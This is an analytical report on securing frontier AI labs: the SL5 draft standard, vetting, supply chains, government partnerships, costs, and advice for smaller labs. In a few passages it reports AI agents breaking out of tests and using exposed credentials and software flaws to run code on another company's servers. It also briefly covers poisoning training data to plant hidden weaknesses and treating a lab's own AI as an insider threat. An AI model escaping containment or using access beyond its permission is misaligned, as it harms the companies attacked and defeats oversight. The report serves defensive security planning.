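
### Suppliers and training data

A weakness hidden in a chip at the factory could defeat every later protection. Labs therefore have to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass their security requirements down to subcontractors, and inspect critical parts before use and periodically afterwards, for instance with X-rays and electrical tests. They should test a sample of AI chips to confirm that the server can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned software.

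The standard also calls for several suppliers where possible, so that compromising one does not compromise everything. This is difficult for AI chips, and the standard allows other safeguards where the market offers little choice. Thiergart said in her talk that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States.

Training data are part of the supply chain too. An attacker could publish text or code designed to give any model trained on it a hidden weakness, then wait for a lab to collect it. The screening must cover images, audio, video and configuration files as well as text. But Thiergart and colleagues say today's best detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A staging area can hold back only what the lab recognises as dangerous.

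### Who may enter

The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. At the top two levels, the lab also interviews employees and people who know them. The lab repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest, so the levels differ mainly in how closely it monitors people between checks.

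Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth must also give notice of their travel, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Every operation on the weights needs two people, at least one of them a custodian. The standard also treats the lab's AI agents as possible insider threats, but leaves specific defences against them to later versions.

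The entry rules fit poorly with the rest of the design. Every place where people can use the SL5 Network is a Red Zone, and only someone with a custodian's clearance may enter one unescorted. Most researchers don't need direct access to the weights, but the lab would have to either clear them as custodians or have a custodian escort them all day. With 500 researchers and one escort for every five, it would need 100 custodians. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people.

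### A researcher's day

A researcher at such a lab would leave her phone outside, pass through the vestibule and work at a wired computer in a windowless room. She couldn't search the web, and if she needed a software library, she would have to request it and wait for the lab to screen it.

She could still write code and try out ideas quickly, because the wider SL5 Network allows experiments without full human review if they run in confined environments. She would feel the restrictions most when running code on the protected model. The enclave doesn't allow interactive coding, so she would submit a program, wait for testing and a signature, and then get her results. If each round took four hours, someone who now tries ten variations one after another in a day would manage two.

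The limit on data leaving the enclave would also make it harder to study the model's inner workings. For a model with 100 layers of 10,000 numbers each, at two bytes per number, a full record of its activity takes 2 megabytes per token, so a daily limit of 1 gigabyte would cover 500 tokens. A researcher would have to do the analysis inside the enclave and send out only a summary, which is hard when she doesn't yet know what she is looking for.

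The lab also couldn't serve customers from this network. Thiergart asked in her talk whether a model could answer outside requests at all under SL5. The standard avoids the problem by focusing on internal use, so a lab would either give up the income from its best model or sell a less protected one.

### A training run across several sites

During training, thousands of chips normally exchange model updates after every step, or 8,640 times a day if a step takes ten seconds. This could continue within one enclave. Enclaves in different buildings may not have a direct network connection, and a full set of updates for a large model would far exceed a tight cap on data transfer.

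Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates once a day on encrypted disks. A courier who carries 1 terabyte a day moves an average of 93 megabits a second, about as fast as a home internet connection. The delay is a larger problem than the bandwidth, but reinforcement learning may tolerate it better than other training because each site can spend hours generating and grading attempts before it needs the others' results.

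A lab could also train everything in one building if it had enough power and chips there. The restriction would be unnecessary if long-distance links could withstand attacks by a state. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether these links can, even with several encryption devices in series, and ask for evidence.

### Costs, prototypes and unanswered questions

The draft contains no estimate of what SL5 would cost or how much it would slow research. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is well over ten times the $1 billion budget that RAND assumes for a top-priority attack. However, one facility could protect several models against many operations, which makes the comparison less unfavourable.

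Thiergart has said that the extreme compartmentation usual in secret government programmes would reduce labs' productivity by a prohibitive amount. Her standard imposes less compartmentation on everyday research, but there are no published figures on how much productivity labs would still lose. A lab could measure the loss by having one team work under the rules for a month and comparing its output with that of a similar team working without them.

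The Task Force is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS reports no results yet. Anthropic's own prototypes for isolated networks, which it announced in October 2026, are the closest any lab has come to a test.

The draft also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how the network should keep running when an encryption device fails, and how to vet staff outside the United States. These choices affect the floor plan, so a company that starts building now risks expensive changes later.

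### Why a lab may need its government

A lab can buy shielding and guards, but has no access to intercepted messages like those that exposed the atomic spies. Nevo proposes regular and emergency intelligence reports for AI companies, and faster security clearances so key staff can read them.

Security clearances are hard for most AI researchers to get. A government agency must sponsor the applicant, who must need classified information for official duties, according to a RAND report on federal vetting. Most AI research involves no classified information. Thiergart also considers the process too slow for the industry, which employs many people who aren't US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad.

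California law complicates private vetting by giving candidates the right to request a copy of certain background reports that employers commission. One expert told the Senate that this can keep companies from checking for foreign influence, because a suspected spy could see what investigators know about him. Just Security suggests that the government keep such information and send the lab only a recommendation. This would protect sources, but an innocent researcher might lose a job without learning why or being able to correct a mistake.

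Governments employ hackers whose methods no private company can fully imitate. Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and an insider's login. The lab would then have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. These attacks would reveal far more about SL5 than an inspection would.

Some equipment is also restricted. Only the government and its contractors can get the NSA's strongest certified encryption devices or use a programme that supplies chips from trusted factories.

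### Nevo's sprint and the June 2026 memorandum

Nevo also thinks that labs will spend too little on security on their own, so he proposes a two-to-three-year national effort. The military research agency DARPA would develop tools that rewrite insecure code automatically, and other agencies would release technology that protects hardware from tampering. The Commerce Department would map the supply chain down to individual components and shipping routes. The country might also stockpile critical parts, as it does oil.

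The first secure data centres would be small and would run models but not train them. They would let builders test the design, and could protect a model whose dangers emerged only after training. The government would own the full-scale facilities that followed, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories.

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. Its main purpose is to get advanced AI to the military and intelligence agencies faster, but it also orders agencies to offer labs some of the help that Nevo wants.

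| | Nevo's proposal | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Security goal | The option of SL5 within two to three years | Help in securing the most advanced US models; no level named |
| Who leads | National Security Council and the White House science office | Several agencies, including the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA |
| Secure data centres | Feasibility study, pilots, then full-scale facilities | A roadmap that should include high-security facilities for national security agencies |
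| Test attacks | Quarterly, by intelligence and military hackers | Possible joint exercises with willing companies |
| Vetting | New screening, perhaps with changes to employment law | Possible help for willing companies |
| Threat intelligence | A dedicated programme with regular and emergency reports | Possible sharing with willing companies |

The memorandum commits the government to much less than Nevo proposes. Agencies must develop partnerships, but these "may include" test attacks or vetting, so an agency could comply without offering either. Work on the new data centres depends on money from Congress, and the centres are meant to give national security agencies enough computing power, which may not help a lab that needs a secure place to train its next model.

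Some cooperation already existed. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared specialists help evaluate and harden commercial models, and suggests that the memorandum extends this approach. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that eight AI companies agreed in May to supply their technology for the Pentagon's classified networks.

The roadmap was due by 3 September 2026 and the partnerships by 3 October. The memorandum doesn't require either to be published, and it provides for a classified annex, so the public may have trouble telling whether agencies met the deadlines. NIST works more openly. It has drafted guidance for AI data centres that includes physical isolation for some systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

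### State control, secrecy and concentrated power

A lab that depends on the state for warnings, vetting and testing may find it harder to refuse the state's requests. When Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Under NSPM-11, agencies must now end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy.

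On 12 June, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees too. The department lifted the order on 30 June. A lab under SL5 would have better records of who could use each model, making such an order easier to carry out.

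Defenders of the partnerships can reply that the memorandum offers them only to willing companies. But Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) raises the possibility that joining a planned reserve of private AI experts could become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon. The same could happen with security help. A law could forbid agencies from making warnings about spies conditional on contract terms, which would place little burden on the government.

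In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts differ in emphasis. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, sees the memorandum as the government's attempt to manage its dependence on technology it can't build, and wants Congress to set the limits on how that technology is used. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, finds the policy closer to the Biden administration's than the White House admits and welcomes its emphasis on human accountability, but doubts that people will trust this administration to respect limits. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, is harsher and says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

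State hackers who test a lab's security learn how to break into it. An intelligence agency might keep a flaw secret to use against foreign targets, which would leave the lab exposed to anyone else who found it. The lab could insist on a report of every finding, but it couldn't reliably verify that the report was complete. It could also run its own tests in parallel to look for anything the agency had missed or left out.

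Secrecy would also make the lab harder to oversee. Customers, outside researchers and perhaps most employees couldn't see what its most capable model was doing, while a few executives decided what to use it for. Requiring two people for any operation on the weights stops a single executive from taking a copy, but it doesn't stop leaders who act together. Putting the model in a government-owned building, as Nevo suggests, would add a check on the company but give the president's administration physical control.

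Nevo responds to some of these worries by proposing that the country develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. That is sensible for shielding and chips, which take years to develop and give nobody new powers by themselves. Decisions about who owns the buildings and who may inspect what happens inside are harder to postpone, because whoever controls the buildings when a dangerous model arrives will have little reason to give up that control. Congress could settle both questions before it pays for the first full-scale site, for example by giving a right of entry to inspectors who answer to neither the lab nor the president.

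## How these programmes differ from ordinary company security

Few companies will need a shielded building or simulated attacks by the NSA to test their defences. Most face thieves who want money, and can recover from most of these thieves' attacks. A good security programme for such a company allows for some losses that would be unacceptable at a frontier lab.

### What a good ordinary programme does

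A furniture maker with 300 office staff is of little interest to spies. The most dangerous attacker it is likely to meet is a criminal gang that locks its files and demands a ransom. The company could also lose money to a fake invoice, or customers' details to someone with a stolen password.

A common starting point for such a company is the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency, NIST (2024). It sorts the work into six functions:

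- Govern: decide who is responsible and how much risk the company will accept.
- Identify: find out what the company owns, who supplies it and what could go wrong.
- Protect: control access, train staff and secure data.
- Detect: look for signs of an attack.
- Respond: contain the attack and report it.
- Recover: get normal operations running again.

NIST lists results to aim for and lets each company choose its methods. The company describes how secure it is now and how secure it wants to be, then works towards that level.

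The directors decide how much risk to accept. If a ransomware attack would cost the furniture maker $4 million and has a 3% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $120,000 a year. A control that halves the risk saves $60,000 a year. If the control costs $200,000, the directors can reasonably turn it down, keep good backups and buy insurance.

A company can be certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. To earn the certificate, it assesses its risks, compares its controls with a list of 93, and explains in writing why it has left any out. Outside auditors check that it follows its own rules, and return every year. The listed controls include background checks on job applicants and security terms in suppliers' contracts. In practice, an ordinary company such as a furniture maker would probably check an applicant once and ask a supplier for its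 own certificate.

A lab can use both documents. But unlike RAND's security levels, neither specifies which attackers a company has to stop, so a certificate is weak evidence that a lab could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

Some other companies also have secrets worth stealing. Foreign states have long spied on chip designers and arms makers. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* points out that even a bank may have a model to protect, because a thief could study its fraud detector to learn how to get past it.

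### The two programmes compared

The lab's column in this table describes what RAND's higher levels and the SL5 draft call for. No lab is known to do all of it.

| | Good ordinary programme | Frontier lab's programme | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Criminals after easy money, careless or angry staff | The same, plus rivals and states that chose this target | The gang that broke into Fireworks AI wanted money; the atomic spies did not |
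| Main asset | Customer data, payments, working systems | Weights and research know-how | Linwei Ding took designs for Google's supercomputers |
| Tolerable loss | Whatever the directors accept and can insure | Minor data, but no copy of the newest weights | Anthropic lost business contacts to Cathedral, but apparently no weights |
| Recovery after theft | New passwords, notices to customers, an insurance payment | None for the secret itself | Meta could not recall its leaked model in 2023 |
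| Insiders | One background check, access by job | Repeated checks, two people for sensitive actions | Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload |
| Trust in hardware | Relies on the maker and the cloud provider | Tests chips and mixes suppliers | The CIA secretly co-owned Crypto AG |
| Physical security | Locks, badges, some cameras | Searches for recorders, guarded and shielded rooms | OpenAI found a recorder behind a television |
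| Conduct outside work | Private, apart from second jobs | Staff report foreign contacts, job offers and travel | A Saudi royal tried to recruit Abdulrahman Alfozan |
| Testing | Yearly audit, occasional hired hackers | Constant attacks by elite teams | Hacktron reached OpenAI's code through its forum |
| Information sharing | Notices to regulators, industry alerts | Clues exchanged with rivals and governments | OpenAI gave its distillation findings to an industry body |

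Many of these differences follow from the one in the recovery row. A company can use backups to restore files that a ransomware gang has locked, but a lab can't make copied weights secret again. After a theft, it can only close the gap the thief used, warn its government and speed up work on its next model. So most of the money has to go to preventing theft and detecting it early. Labs still need backups, because gangs and saboteurs attack them too.

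An ordinary company, such as a furniture maker, assumes that its builders and computer suppliers are honest, and it would gain almost nothing from searching a new wall for hidden devices. *SL5 Control Catalog*, a draft online list of controls for labs, lets a lab drop such assumptions one at a time. It has extra settings for a lab that distrusts its construction firm or treats its own AI as a possible insider threat.

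Ordinary companies and AI labs can both pay outsiders to report security flaws, but a lab has more to lose from handling the reports badly. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes a flaw that would have let an intruder on someone's device read all their ChatGPT conversations. Patrick Wardle, whose team reported the flaw in September 2026, said the report languished until he contacted friends at OpenAI and its security chief. OpenAI fixed the flaw, paid the team $500 and has since raised its rewards.

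Labs also need information that only governments have. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The force has set up a committee on reporting and responding to AI risks, but labs don't yet know whether it will warn them about spies.

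### One decision, worked both ways

Suppose a software company sells a cloud assistant that reads all of a customer's documents, chats and meeting notes, and answers questions about them. It saves each user half an hour a week, or 24 hours over a working year. The furniture maker and a frontier lab both want it.

The furniture maker's 300 staff would save 7,200 hours, worth $432,000 at $60 an hour. If intruders have a 2% chance each year of stealing the documents through the assistant, and a theft would cost $3 million in lawyers, repairs and lost customers, the expected annual loss is $60,000. The company should therefore buy the assistant.

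The lab's 1,000 researchers would save 24,000 hours, worth $12 million at $500 an hour. But the documents hold years of research know-how, and losing it to a rival might cost the lab $1 billion. A foreign state might attack the software company just to get at the lab, so the yearly chance of theft might be 5%, which makes the expected loss $50 million a year.

The lab has other choices besides buying the assistant as it comes or refusing it. All these figures are invented:

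| Choice | Time saved per year | Chance of theft per year | Loss from a theft | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker: all documents | $432,000 | 2% | $3 million | $60,000 | $372,000 |
| Lab: all documents | $12 million | 5% | $1 billion | $50 million | −$38 million |
| Lab: no research documents | $4 million | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Lab: all documents, on its own servers | $12 million | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $1 million, after $1 million in running costs |
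| Lab: own servers, access limited by project | $10 million | 1% | $100 million | $1 million | $8 million, after $1 million in running costs |

The value of the documents matters more here than the attacker. The furniture maker should still buy at the lab's 5% risk, because it would expect to lose only $150,000. The lab should still refuse even if its risk were as low as the furniture maker's 2%, since it would expect to lose $20 million. The lab would need a risk of 1.2% or less to break even with all its documents in the cloud, and nobody can estimate such a risk that precisely. For the same reason, the $1 million gain in the fourth row is too small to count on.

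A furniture maker or an AI lab can cancel an AI assistant after a breach, but the lab gains little from doing so. The furniture maker can change its passwords, its insurer pays part of the bill, and the stolen price lists soon go out of date. But a rival can keep using a training method stolen from the lab. A short trial is hardly safer, because the assistant has to read the lab's whole archive before it is useful. The lab also might not find out about a theft, so a first year with no known thefts doesn't prove that its estimate of the risk was right.

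An outside product can also expose material it doesn't hold, as OpenAI's forum did. The tokens that Hacktron found there worked on GitHub as well as ChatGPT, according to Rai in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*. A lab can protect itself from a supplier's mistakes by running the assistant on its own servers, but that would not have stopped Alfozan, who prosecutors say used OpenAI's own AI tool to look up executives' meetings. The lab therefore also needs to limit access by project, even though each researcher then finds a little less.

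### Why cybersecurity and opsec need one plan

A hidden recorder could have captured what OpenAI's executives said nearby even if the company had patched every server it owned, and discretion among staff could not have kept Hacktron off a forum server with an undiscovered flaw.

Attackers also combine the two kinds of weakness. Rai reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face login details left exposed online and used them, along with software flaws, to run code on the company's servers. Either better habits or better engineering could have stopped the attack, since the first would have kept the login details private and the second might have removed the flaws.

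In many companies, the IT department looks after servers, a facilities manager hires the guards and the personnel department does the vetting. If an employee kept turning up near the executives' offices, looked up their meetings and stopped reporting his foreign trips, each department would know only one of these facts, and none would have much reason to worry.

Someone senior therefore has to see all three. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* describes Anthropic's plans for an executive risk council, an in-house security team and a programme that encourages employees to report risks. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* adds that the company had built the council and the team by spring 2025.

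Combining the records creates a new danger, because a single file of badge scans, search histories, debts and relatives abroad would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to pressure. The lab can keep the records separate and let an investigator combine them only for a named case, with a second person's approval.

### Security, openness and research speed

In a post quoted by The Indian Express, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote that AI leaders are competing too hard to sacrifice speed for security. He said it is "more important to them to move fast than to be secure", even from America's greatest adversaries.

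Frenkel and colleagues give an example that supports him. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring tests of its newest models. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and acknowledges that it needs to improve its security faster.

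Anthropic's recent decisions are evidence against DePue, because they show that a leading lab can choose to delay training a model. In late August 2026 the company assigned 150 product engineers mainly to security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it later postponed training its next model from November to January. The company wanted the delay, of at least six weeks, to protect its weights better and to work on alignment (making the model act as people intend). It also moved more than 100 other employees to this work. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. One company's delay doesn't refute DePue, especially after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests at several labs.

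Whether a delay to add security protections is worthwhile depends on which rival a lab fears. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. For a lab with a nine-month (39-week) lead over a Chinese developer, a six-week delay uses up 15% of the lead. If theft would wipe out the whole lead, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points. In practice the threshold is probably lower, because the same protections will cover later models.

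The same delay gives up almost half the lead over an American rival three months behind, and that rival is much less likely to break in. A chief executive who thinks mainly about other American labs will tend to agree with DePue, while one who thinks mainly about China has good reason to slow down. This may be why companies that warn loudly about Chinese spies still hesitate to pay for the security to keep them out.

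Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, makes a related argument about safety in general. He thinks a company can take longer over each model without necessarily losing the race, according to *I worked at OpenAI*, AInauten's summary of his Guardian article. He can't prove this, because no lab has yet slowed down for long while its rivals kept their pace.

Hardly anyone has measured how much security slows research. The best account concerns OpenAI, which began "tenting" its projects, so that only people it had admitted to a project could see or discuss the work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that unnamed people close to the company said this slowed development and made it harder for teams to collaborate, though none of them said by how much.

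One of them also said that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but OpenAI later gave people access to the particular parts they needed. This takes more administration than all-or-nothing access, but it lets researchers do their work without seeing more than they need to.

Faster approvals would probably help as much as fewer restrictions. If each of 1,000 researchers needs one approval a week and loses two hours waiting for it, the lab loses 2,000 hours a week, the work of 50 full-time staff. If the wait falls to six minutes, the lab loses 100 hours. A lab that tracked waiting times could find out which rules were slowing people down and automate routine approvals.

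AI can do some of the checking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them, while people still make the decisions with serious consequences. Labs can therefore increase monitoring without giving researchers more forms to fill in, but a security team that sees only the alerts the AI passes on will miss any threats it wrongly dismisses.

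Outside software is convenient, and giving it up is expensive. Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron asked why OpenAI used Slack "to build your nuclear Manhattan projects". Anthropic is now replacing some outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral's attack failed against the company's own software and succeeded through its suppliers' software, which gives some support for this approach. But fewer outsiders look for flaws in private software, and employees may go back to texting one another about their work if the replacement is unpleasant to use.

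Openness speeds up work, and it also lets employees object to practices they would otherwise not know about. The staff who warned OpenAI's executives knew how the company was running its tests. Under strict tenting, perhaps only the project's own members would have known, and they had the most to lose from a delay. A lab can reduce this problem by letting a few people outside each project read its security and safety records.

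Employees may also leave if they feel the company suspects them. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* notes concerns about xenophobia in sensitive technology jobs, in an industry where much of the talent is of Asian descent.

### What a smaller lab can do first

A lab with 40 employees can't assign 150 engineers to security, and usually doesn't need to. If its models are no better than those anyone can download, a thief gains little from stealing the weights. Its customers' data and the keys to its accounts are probably more attractive. So are its connections to larger companies. For example, details from a breach at the contractor Mercor helped outsiders find Claude Mythos.

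These steps are cheap, and most of them take days or weeks:

1. List the few things the lab can't afford to lose, and who can reach each of them. NIST publishes short guides that help smaller organisations get started.
2. Require a physical security key for every important login. Cut the number of people and programs that can open the weights, and shut down services that nobody uses.
3. Block outgoing traffic by default on the machines that hold weights, and allow only the destinations they need. Anthropic did this on its computing clusters in 2026, as ITPro reports.
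4. Have an AI agent examine the most important systems, at first with permission only to read. Greg Brockman said one found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and spent another hour fixing them.
5. Publish an address for reporting flaws and name the person who must answer. Wardle should not have needed friends inside the company.
6. Spend an afternoon on the five steps of opsec. Agree what nobody discusses in cafés or with recruiters, look behind the meeting-room television, and ask staff to mention strangers who take an unusual interest in their work.

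Even with everything on the list in place, a determined state could probably still get in, and a trusted employee could still photograph a screen. But Hacktron and Cathedral both got in through ordinary gaps, and a small lab can close many of those without slowing anyone down much.

A lab can put off shielded rooms, special chips and staff clearances unless it plans to train a model more capable than those available to download. RAND's 2024 report suggests that the necessary protections could take five years to put in place, according to SecurityWeek. A small lab with such plans should therefore ask about confidential computing and isolated networks before signing a long contract for computing power.
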